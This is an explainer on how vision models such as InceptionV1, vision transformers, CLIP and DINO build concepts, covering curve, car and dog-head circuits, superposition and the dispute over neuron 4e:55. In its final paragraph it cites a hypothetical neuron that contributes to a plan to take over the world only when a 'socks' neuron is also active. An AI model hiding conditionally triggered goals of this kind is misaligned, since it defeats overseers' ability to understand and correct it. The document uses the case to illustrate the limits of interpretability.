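# How vision models build concepts, recognise them across artistic styles, and misclassify images

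## Image classifiers, concepts, circuits and the difference between content and style

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a list, such as "tabby cat" or "ski resort". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with constants, called weights, that are learned from example images. Nobody gives the network a description of a cat, but researchers find parts of it that respond to recognisable things, such as fur, an ear or a wheel. They also find that later parts get their values by combining the values of earlier ones. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers study which visual properties a network detects and how it combines them to identify a class. They can also test whether a network uses the same steps to classify a photographed cat and a drawn cat as "cat".

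### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of a cat, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, enters a network as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes these numbers with filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). It then does the same at every other spot. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs, called a channel. Filters in the next layer take all the channels from the previous layer as input.

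InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a CNN that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), and interpretability researchers have studied it closely. Its first layer turns the photograph into 64 channels on a grid of 112 by 112 positions. From there the grid shrinks while the number of channels grows: 480 channels at 28 by 28, then 832 at 14 by 14, and finally 1,024 at 7 by 7. Averaging each of those last channels over its 49 positions leaves a vector *v* of 1,024 numbers, with almost all information about position gone. The final layer holds 1,024 weights for every class and computes

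*z* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*v*₁₀₂₄ + *b*

where *b* is a constant for the class. The total *z* is the class's logit. A last step, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes, which gives probabilities. A great deal follows from the fact that the logit is a plain sum. Two pictures can get the same logit for "cat" from quite different contributions, and a wrong class can win because enough small contributions happen to favour it.

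The vision transformer that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) instead cuts the same photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. An extra vector, the class token, starts out identical for every image and gathers information as it passes through the network.

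Each transformer layer (the "Base" size has 12) then performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes how well it matches every token in the image, turns those matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture of the tokens' information. Then a small two-layer network, the MLP, transforms each token separately. Both operations add their results to the token's vector, so the vector equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added. Researchers can therefore split it into the contributions of individual components (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability). At the end, a final layer computes the logits from the class token's vector.

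A CNN filter covers only a small neighbourhood and applies the same weights everywhere. A transformer's attention can connect a patch on the cat's ear with one on its tail in the very first layer, but the network has to learn from scratch which patches are neighbours, so it needs more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet alone (the standard set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), they scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. After pre-training on about 300 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large CNN with the same pre-training data.

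### Neurons, features, concepts and circuits

A neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer or one hidden dimension of a transformer layer. Its activation is its value for a given image. A concept is a visual property that a person can recognise and that some part of the model responds to, such as "wheel" or "striped fur". Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units that people have no name for. Networks may well contain many of these unnamed concepts, and a search that starts from human vocabulary will miss them.

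Researchers speak of features because a single neuron often does not stand for a single concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on InceptionV1, defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of neurons. If *h* is the list of activations in a layer and *φ* is the direction, the feature's strength is roughly the product *φ* · *h*. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. The essay defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them across layers. A positive weight from "wheel" to "car" means that evidence of a wheel raises the activation for car, while a negative weight would lower it.

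A concept may be spread over many neurons for several reasons. A network can contain near-duplicates, such as a handful of neurons that all respond to heads. In a transformer, the running sum of vectors does not favour individual dimensions, so any direction can store a feature equally well. The reason that has shaped research most is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, the other two have a value of −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. When two are active together, each has half its full value. The scheme therefore works only while few features are active at once, which is plausible for images, since most contain neither a wheel nor a snout. Sharing also produces polysemantic neurons, which respond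 to several things that seem unrelated.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to begin investigating a network. Researchers can take it apart and ask what each piece does, or they can start with a human concept and search for the piece that matches it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or layers, so how to take them apart is itself an unsolved problem.

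### Labels, captions and no labels at all

The features a network responds to depend on its training as well as its design. The oldest common training method uses class labels. For each ImageNet photograph, training adjusts the weights so that the logit of the correct class rises relative to the others. The network can therefore learn to use any feature that separates the classes in the training photographs, whether or not that feature belongs to the object.

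OpenAI's CLIP learns from captions instead of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every image with every text. It then adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion mismatched ones.

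To classify the cat photograph, a user writes one sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat.", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector lies closest to the image vector. Once both vectors have length one, cosine similarity is again a weighted sum, with the text vector supplying the weights, so the text network produces a classifier's final layer. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's labelled training images. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting the class name into that sentence instead of using the name alone, and another 3.5 by averaging 80 different prompts. Bare names work less well partly because some are ambiguous, as with "crane", which is both a bird and a machine. The default prompt also names a medium, a photo, as well as an object.

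DINO learns from images without labels or captions. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network with the same architecture when the two receive different crops of the same image. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. Given a crop of a cat's ear, for example, the student must match the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the cat. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could match by giving the same output for every image, so the method adjusts the teacher's output in two ways to prevent this. One adjustment stops any single dimension from dominating, and the other stops the output from becoming uniform across dimensions.

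Class labels are needed only after DINO has been trained. One can then classify a new image by a vote among the 20 labelled images with the most similar DINO vectors, or by training a single linear layer on the vectors. Caron and colleagues reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet using the vote with a small transformer, and 80.1% using a linear layer with a larger one. The network also learned the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, a later account of the method (2025), compares object masks taken from attention maps with the true outlines and reports an overlap score of 45.9 for DINO, against 27.3 for a transformer trained with labels on the same images.

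The training methods also differ in how they treat appearance. DINO randomly changes the colours of its crops, blurs them or inverts their bright tones, and trains the network to give the same output despite these changes. That should push the network towards ignoring some aspects of style, although none of these changes turns a photograph into a drawing. CLIP's training alters images only by cropping them, and a caption may well mention that a picture is a sketch, so CLIP has some reason to keep information about style.

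CLIP and DINO are training methods, and researchers have applied both to CNNs and transformers. CLIP's successors include SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learned from more than 40 billion image-text pairs. In *DINOv3*, a successor to DINO, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters that performs about as well as CLIP's successors on whole-image tasks and clearly better on tasks that need a description of every patch.

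### What is shown and how it is shown

A photograph, a line drawing and an oil painting can all show the same cat sitting in profile. Their content is what they have in common: the animal, its shape, and the position of its ears and tail. Their style is how each one renders that content. The photograph shows the fur as a fine texture in natural colours, the oil painting shows it as brushstrokes, perhaps in unnatural colours, and the line drawing omits it, leaving most of the area inside the outline blank. A group of images that share a style, such as sketches or clip art, is called a domain. A feature for fur texture may be strongly active for the photograph and inactive for the drawing, while a feature for pointed ears could in principle respond to all three.

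The distinction between content and style is useful, but it does not always hold. A cubist portrait moves the eyes and splits the nose into planes, so its style changes shape and layout, which would otherwise count as content. Surface patterns usually count as style, since they differ between a photograph and a painting, but a zebra's stripes are also content because without them the animal looks like a horse.

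Experiments also have difficulty separating content from style. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) used a style-transfer algorithm to give a photographed cat the skin texture of an elephant. A standard CNN classified the result as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%. The classifier treated the skin as evidence of content, although the algorithm had treated it as style. Neither is simply wrong, because elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant. Whether a texture counts as style depends on the class, so any measurement of how well a model separates content from style depends on what researchers count as style.

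### Active, readable and used

The claim that a network "has a concept of fur" can rest on very different findings. The weakest is that some neuron or feature is active when fur is present. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a CNN that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, they compared the image regions where it was most active with maps of 1,825 concepts. One neuron's best match was airplanes, although no training label mentioned them. The overlap was only 9.0% of the two regions' combined area, but the neuron's peak activation alone separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This is good evidence of what activates the neuron, but it doesn't show whether anything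 later in the network depends on that neuron.

Researchers can also test whether information is readable from a layer. They freeze the network and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the layer's activations. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applied probes to two CNNs that classify mainly by texture, using images whose shape and texture belonged to different objects. The probes still identified shape with 77.9% accuracy in the convolutional layers of AlexNet and 66.2% near the end of ResNet-50. Accuracy for shape then fell in the classification layers, which suggests that they discard shape information. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, likewise found that CNNs with a texture bias encode much shape information, largely in their last few layers. A network can therefore carry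 information that has little influence on its answer. However, a flexible probe may work out the property itself from incidental cues. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing their results with how well the same probe learns random labels.

To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they set a neuron or feature to zero or to its average value and see what changes. Bau and colleagues switched off the four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort", which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and with 20 neurons off it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

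An earlier study found that a neuron's selectivity for one class does little to predict its importance for overall accuracy, and warned against reading much into single neurons. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that selectivity predicts a neuron's importance reasonably well for accuracy on specific classes. The ski-resort result fits this reply, because an average over hundreds of classes hides the damage to one.

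Ablation also has limits. The output may stay the same even if the network uses the feature, because a duplicate or another pathway can make up for the loss. A change in the output may come from disturbing other concepts that share the same neurons. Even without these problems, ablation shows only that the output depends on the feature, and researchers need to trace the circuit to learn how.

Even if a model labels all three pictures "cat", it remains unclear how ears, fur and a face become a cat feature, whether a neuron that responds to several objects represents one concept or several, and how far a proposed circuit can be trusted. It is also unclear whether the drawing and the painting activate the same features as the photograph, which cue determines the label when shape and texture disagree, whether a model stores content separately from style, and whether it can recognise a cat in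 a medium in which it has never been shown one. The same computation produces both correct labels and errors, including errors where the sofa behind the cat determines the class.

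## How a concept is built from simpler features, layer by layer

Researchers have traced by hand how InceptionV1 builds a few of its concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes the best-known cases, which are a curve, a car and a dog's head. The essay is still the clearest account of two operations. One combines parts in an arrangement, and the other accepts any of several alternatives, which lets a single neuron respond to pictures that look quite different.

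### A neuron as a weighted sum

A neuron in a convolutional layer has a separate activation at every position of the layer's grid. Written as a formula, the filter's weighted sum followed by the ReLU is:

*a*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*(*c*, *i*, *j*) · *h*(*c*, *x* + *i*, *y* + *j*))

Here *h*(*c*, *x* + *i*, *y* + *j*) is the activation of channel *c* in the previous layer, *i* steps to the right of position (*x*, *y*) and *j* steps below it. The sum runs over every channel and every step within the filter's window, and *b* is a constant. With a window of 5 by 5 positions and 480 incoming channels, a neuron has 12,000 weights.

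Each weight applies to one channel at one position. If channel *c* responds to wheels, a large positive *w*(*c*, 0, 2) means that a wheel two steps below the centre raises the neuron's activation. The 25 weights from one channel therefore form a small map of where that channel's concept raises or lowers the neuron's activation.

In the first layer such maps are easy to read, because the incoming channels are just red, green and blue. In later layers, a map can't be interpreted without knowing what the incoming channel responds to. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the problem to reverse-engineering a computer program, where the variables need names before the instructions make sense. They name neurons mostly by using feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to make a chosen neuron as active as possible. A picture full of wheels suggests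 the name "wheel", and researchers can check the name against the photographs that activate the neuron most.

### From edges to curves to circles

The curve circuit is the most thoroughly studied of the three. It begins in the first layer with Gabor filters, each of which responds to an edge or stripe at one angle. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a discussion of what counts as explaining a network, summarises how Gabor filters combine into rough lines, how these combine into lines and early curves, and how those combine into full curve detectors. The layer that researchers have studied most has ten full detectors. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, so one neuron is most active for the top of an arch and another for the bottom of a bowl.

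The positive weights from an early curve detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for a short piece of curve, running in the right direction, at each point along the arc. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. For a full detector with a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

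The network next combines full curve detectors into circle detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows circle detectors that receive positive weights from curve detectors in every orientation, arranged so that the arcs close into a ring. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector, and large curve detectors in later layers feed a large one.

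In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that the full curve neurons respond to curves largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture, which are some of the ways a photograph differs from a drawing. A pencilled arc and the rim of a photographed wheel can therefore activate the same neuron. Some consistency across styles arises simply because both pictures contain the same edges.

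### A car as parts in an arrangement

In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cars. Its main inputs are channels in the previous layer that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The window channel has its positive weights in the upper part of the neuron's field, and the wheel channel has them in the lower part.

In a photograph of a car from the side, the previous layer's window channel is active along a band near the roof, and its wheel channel is active at two spots near the ground. The network computes the car neuron's activation at every position. When the neuron's field is centred on the car's doors, the window activations are multiplied by the positive weights at the top and the wheel activations by the positive weights at the bottom. Both products are large, so their sum is well above zero. If the field is centred on the road, the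 wheels fall in its upper part, where they don't raise the sum, and the total is lower. Voss and colleagues visualised what all the weights at each position respond to together in the same kind of neuron, and also found windows above wheels.

This is the arrangement operation, in which several parts each raise a neuron's activation when they appear in a particular position. The curve and circle detectors work the same way, with short arcs as the parts.

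Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, point out that this explanation of how the network detects a car leaves out how it detects the wheels and windows. A full account would trace the wheel neuron back through circles and curves to the pixels, and do the same for the window neuron. They also ask what justifies picking out three incoming channels when hundreds of others have weights to the same neuron.

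The car feature is harder to follow in the next layer, which has no neuron for cars alone. The feature is spread over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues saw this as a case of superposition. But *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, has since argued that the field misread the standard evidence for superposition.

### A dog's head facing either way

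ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for dogs' heads. When a dog in profile faces left, its snout is to the left of its eyes and its neck is to the right. When it faces right, the snout and neck swap sides, so weights that suit one pose are wrong for the other.

The network detects dog heads in either pose over four layers. The first three contain two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. Each pathway detects a head by the arrangement of its parts. For example, one pair of neurons responds to a head joined to a neck, with one neuron requiring the head to be on the left and the other requiring it to be on the right. The weights between the pathways are negative, so strong evidence for a left-facing head lowers the activations of the right-facing neurons, and vice versa, which sharpens the difference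 between the two. In the last layer, a neuron has positive weights from both pathways and responds to a dog's head in either pose.

That last step is the alternatives operation, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". It uses the same formula as the arrangement operation, with different weights and a different constant. A neuron that detects an arrangement should need combined input from several features to become active, while any one input should be enough for a neuron that detects alternatives.

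Position still matters in the last step. The regions with positive weights extend from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in the other for right-facing heads, so the snouts in the two poses converge on the same point. Because the weights between the pathways are negative, evidence for one pose partly cancels evidence for the other. Olah and colleagues compare this to an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

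"Zoom In" describes it as surprising that training produced anything so orderly. A network could detect dogs in any pose much more simply by adding up eyes, fur and snout wherever they occur. InceptionV1 does some of this too, because certain parts of the head influence the later neurons directly, bypassing both pathways. The two-pathway account therefore describes the main route, and the essay does not measure how much of the final activation comes through it.

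Mirrored pairs of neurons are common in the middle layers of InceptionV1, while the early layers contain more rotated copies. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) suggests a reason for such symmetry. It proves that if a network's overall function respects a symmetry, some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer respecting a symmetry too. The proof assumes that the function determines the weights closely enough, which mathematicians have proved for many kinds of network but not all. InceptionV1 should give a dog much the same label whether it faces left or right, so we would roughly expect mirrored neurons, though the network's symmetry is only approximate.

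Left-facing and right-facing heads activate largely different neurons in earlier layers, then the same neuron in a later layer. The same operation can combine features other than poses. If one earlier neuron responds to photographed wheels and another to drawn ones, a later neuron with positive weights from both will respond to wheels in either medium. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes most neurons in one CLIP model as extreme examples of neurons that respond to several distinct cases.

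### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and real neurons have thousands of inputs. Suppose one neuron in an early layer responds to dark, shaded tyres and another responds to thin rings with spokes. A wheel neuron in the next layer takes input from both, each with a weight of 1, and adds a constant of −0.5.

A photographed wheel activates the tyre neuron at 2.0 and the ring neuron at 0.5, so the wheel neuron's activation is 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. A drawn wheel leaves the tyre neuron at zero and activates the ring neuron at 2.0, which gives 0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. A patch of road activates them at 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1, and this negative total becomes zero. The wheel neuron is active for both wheels. A later neuron that receives only its value gets a slightly weaker signal for the drawing, but nothing else that indicates the medium.

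Suppose that a car neuron has a field of just two cells, one above the other. A window in the upper cell and a wheel in the lower cell each have a weight of 1, and the constant is −1. A part in the wrong cell (a window below or a wheel above) has a weight of *k*. The table gives the car neuron's activation for two values of *k*, assuming that windows and wheels are equally strong within each medium.

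| Image | Upper cell | Lower cell | *k* = −0.5 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed car | window, 2.0 | wheel, 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Drawn car | window, 1.5 | wheel, 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wheel alone | empty | wheel, 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Scrambled car | wheel, 2.0 | window, 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Both versions of the neuron have their largest weights for windows above and wheels below, so a diagram of only those weights would look identical for the two. But with *k* = 0.6, the neuron has only a weak preference for this arrangement, and a scrambled car with its wheels above its windows gets almost half the activation of an intact one.

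Even with *k* = −0.5, the neuron can still fire for the scrambled car. The network also computes the neuron one step further down, where the misplaced window falls in the upper cell and the lower cell is empty, which gives an activation of 2.0 − 1 = 1.0. The final layers of InceptionV1 average over positions, so moderate activation in an odd place can contribute to a class's score.

Lowering the constant to −3 would make the neuron stricter. A wheel alone would then give zero, and so would the scrambled car for either value of *k*. The photographed car would still give 1.0, but the drawn car would also give zero (1.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 0). With a plain sum and a threshold, a neuron that responds only when all the parts are present will also tend to miss faint versions of them, and drawings may well produce fainter versions in a network trained on photographs.

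Hamblin and colleagues observed something similar in a real neuron in AlexNet, an older CNN. The neuron responds to concentric circles. They showed it quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations, and most of these activated it to some degree, so it does not need the whole circle. They then removed all the connections except those that mattered for one particular arc. The neuron still responded to arcs of various sizes at that rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. The connections for two different rotations overlapped by less than 10%. Right-angled corners pushed the neuron's value below zero through separate connections. Because arcs raise the weighted sum and corners lower it, the neuron can distinguish a circle from a square without needing any particular arc.

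### How well the evidence supports these circuits

A handful of pictures can give the wrong idea of what a neuron detects. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve neurons show clocks, so someone looking at them quickly might think the neuron detects clocks. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to rule out such mistakes, each making up for a weakness in another.

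They began with feature visualisation, which produced curves every time, even when they set it to produce varied images. This shows only that curves cause the neuron's strongest activations. To cover the rest of the range, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The neuron's activations clearly separated the groups. The team also drew artificial curves so they could vary one property at a time, and some of these drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. When they rotated a photograph that activated one curve neuron, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

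Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's average activation over ImageNet. "Curve Detectors" attributes the rest to noise and to curves too subtle for the person labelling the images to notice. Tracing the activation back to the previous layer did reveal faint curves in many of the remaining images. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve's angle or bend could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron generally responds to curves, but not to every curve.

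To find out how the network computes a curve, researchers read the procedure off the weights and then tried to reproduce it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training, to produce a set of curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, compares these with the trained neurons and finds that their responses to drawn curves roughly match over a range of sizes and orientations. This is strong evidence that the procedure works, but weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else, because the match is approximate and the many small weights that the researchers did not interpret could also contribute.

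There is less evidence for the car and dog circuits, and it consists mainly of visualisations, photographs and the layout of the larger weights. Olah also reports one intervention on the dog circuit. After the team removed the neuron for a right-facing head with a neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as the two-pathway account predicts. This is better evidence than a diagram because it shows that the network's answers depend on the pathway.

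Reading weights also has a technical weakness. InceptionV1 reduces its channels to a much smaller number before many of its larger filters. Researchers usually multiply the weights on either side of this bottleneck together, which ignores the ReLU in between. Voss and colleagues give an example of how multiplying across layers can mislead. Some neurons respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, whichever side the fine pattern is on. The positive weights for one case cancel the negative weights for the other, so fine patterns two layers back appear to have no influence when they have a strong one. These neurons respond to either of two alternatives, so multiplying the weights can hide the operation that makes a neuron respond to different-looking images.

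It is also hard to know how typical these circuits are. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. The team picked circuits that were clear enough to explain, and in some cases picked the cleanest neurons within a circuit. Most later work selects connections automatically. Hamblin and colleagues did this to measure how well a few connections could reproduce a neuron's activations, and the results varied widely. Some neurons in AlexNet kept their pattern of activation with 0.1% of their connections, while others lost it quickly as connections were removed. For one neuron, 13 of 12,864 connections were enough for a close match, and they showed that it mostly detects a magenta dot, although its visualisation suggests something far more elaborate.

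The ten neurons in the curve family leave gaps between some orientations. Gorton (2024) studied InceptionV1 again using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. This revealed more curve features, which had gone unnoticed because no single neuron represents them. Searching one neuron at a time can therefore miss parts of a circuit, even where the hand-traced account is strongest.

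Curve detectors also appear in other CNNs, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, though Olah and colleagues called their evidence for shared features anecdotal. They had no comparable evidence that the car or dog circuit exists in other networks. These networks are all CNNs. A transformer computes its attention weights separately for each image, so it need not represent "windows above, wheels below" as a fixed grid of weights.

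## Whether a neuron that fires for different objects holds one concept

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, written 4e:55, responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The same network's dog-head neuron also responds to pictures that look quite different from one another, but "dog's head" describes them all. No such phrase comes to mind for a cat and a car, so for years 4e:55 was a standard example of a polysemantic neuron. That description is now disputed.

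Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. They ruled out a subtle property common to all three, because feature visualisation produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than one pattern. Neurons like this are a serious obstacle to reading circuits from weights. If a neuron that responds to five concepts connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of concepts, and its value doesn't show which pairs matter.

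### Superposition and interference

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron fires for different objects. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises researchers for often treating the two as the same thing. Superposition assumes that a layer has fewer neurons than concepts to represent. This is plausible because layer 4e has 832 neurons, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even before counting ears, wheels and textures.

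A popular explainer, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. The table works through a version in which the five directions lie 72 degrees apart. A feature's read-out is the product *φ* · *h* of its direction and the layer's activations. (A ReLU would remove the negative activations, but the geometry is easier to follow with them.)

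| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Read-out, cat alone | Read-out, cat and spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Leaf | −0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Spoon | −1.00 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Brick | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Car front | 0.81 | −0.59 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Neuron A alone resembles 4e:55 in that it has the same value for a cat face and a car front, and only neuron B distinguishes them. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.31 from each read-out and sets negative results to zero. If the picture shows only the cat, only the cat read-out remains, at 0.69. If it shows the cat and the spoon, both of their read-outs become zero and the leaf read-out remains, at 0.31, although the picture contains no leaf.

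This is called interference, and it does little harm if cats and spoons rarely appear together. It is also weaker in wide layers. A layer with *d* neurons has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. A wide layer could therefore store many more features than it has neurons, with only slight overlap between any two.

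A neuron can look polysemantic without superposition. A network can compute the product of two numbers *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, and a neuron that helps compute the first term will respond when either number is large. Someone who varied one number at a time would see two unrelated triggers, although the network has only two quantities to handle and ample capacity. A comment on the Alignment Forum post adds that a neuron can also look polysemantic when it tracks a concept the observer doesn't know. A neuron that tracked entropy would respond both to a gas getting warmer and to two gases mixing, which would puzzle anyone who hadn't studied thermodynamics.

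### A V shape in cats and cars

In October 2026 Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In", proposed that the usual description of 4e:55 had been a mistake of this last kind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, he recalls looking at the images for 4e:55 hundreds of times before asking what single thing they might have in common. He then concluded, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron".

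One neuron responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars seen at an angle, both of which come to a point. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and reports that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. A dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate the neuron, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

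Cammarata also reports more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that each respond to one pose, whether the object in that pose is a car, a dog or something else. A researcher who describes neurons by listing objects would label such a neuron "cars and dogs" and call it polysemantic. Cammarata suggests trying to describe a neuron without naming any group of objects. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him going further and asking what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks, instead of what it depicts.

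Cammarata also reinterprets the car circuit from "Zoom In". The 2020 essay took the spread of a car feature across dog neurons as a sign that the network was storing the feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. If he is right, the most direct evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 no longer holds, although superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network.

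Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata then trained versions with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and now counts 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. He also varied the size 300-fold. If a lack of room forces unrelated features together, smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to unrelated features. He found broader neurons instead, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specialised ones. This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because he varied the shortage of room that is supposed to cause superposition. But it comes from modified networks, and it depends on what Cammarata accepts as "easily interpretable".

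### Recursive generalisation

The essay explains apparent polysemanticity more broadly through recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's responses branch out during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though the final phrase doesn't contain the string "iy". The neuron's grouping of features therefore reflects how its responses developed, whereas superposition groups features because they rarely occur together, which gives an observer almost no information about how they are related.

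If 4e:55 detects only a V shape, every picture that activates it should contain one, whereas a neuron that has branched through recursive generalisation may respond to some pictures without one. Training could have made 4e:55 respond first to pointed contours, then to cats, because many have pointed faces, and then to whiskers, so that it responds even to a cat with a round face. Head Topics reports that a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying common feature. The revised claim is more plausible given the 2020 visualisations, but weaker than the original slogan, because a neuron that detects cats, cars and a shape they share does not obviously hold one concept.

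### How much should "one meaning" allow?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters for the V shape because almost every photograph contains two edges that meet at an angle, so "V shape" could fit nearly any list of images after the fact. The images that don't activate the neuron therefore matter as much as those that do. The snail's shell is a good negative case. The dobermann is less clear because its head is roughly wedge-shaped, and anyone counting it as evidence needs to say in advance what width and angle make a V.

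Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world, but only when a neuron for socks is also active. In an image classifier, even if V shapes account for the strongest activations of 4e:55, the weaker ones may have another cause and still add to the score of some class.

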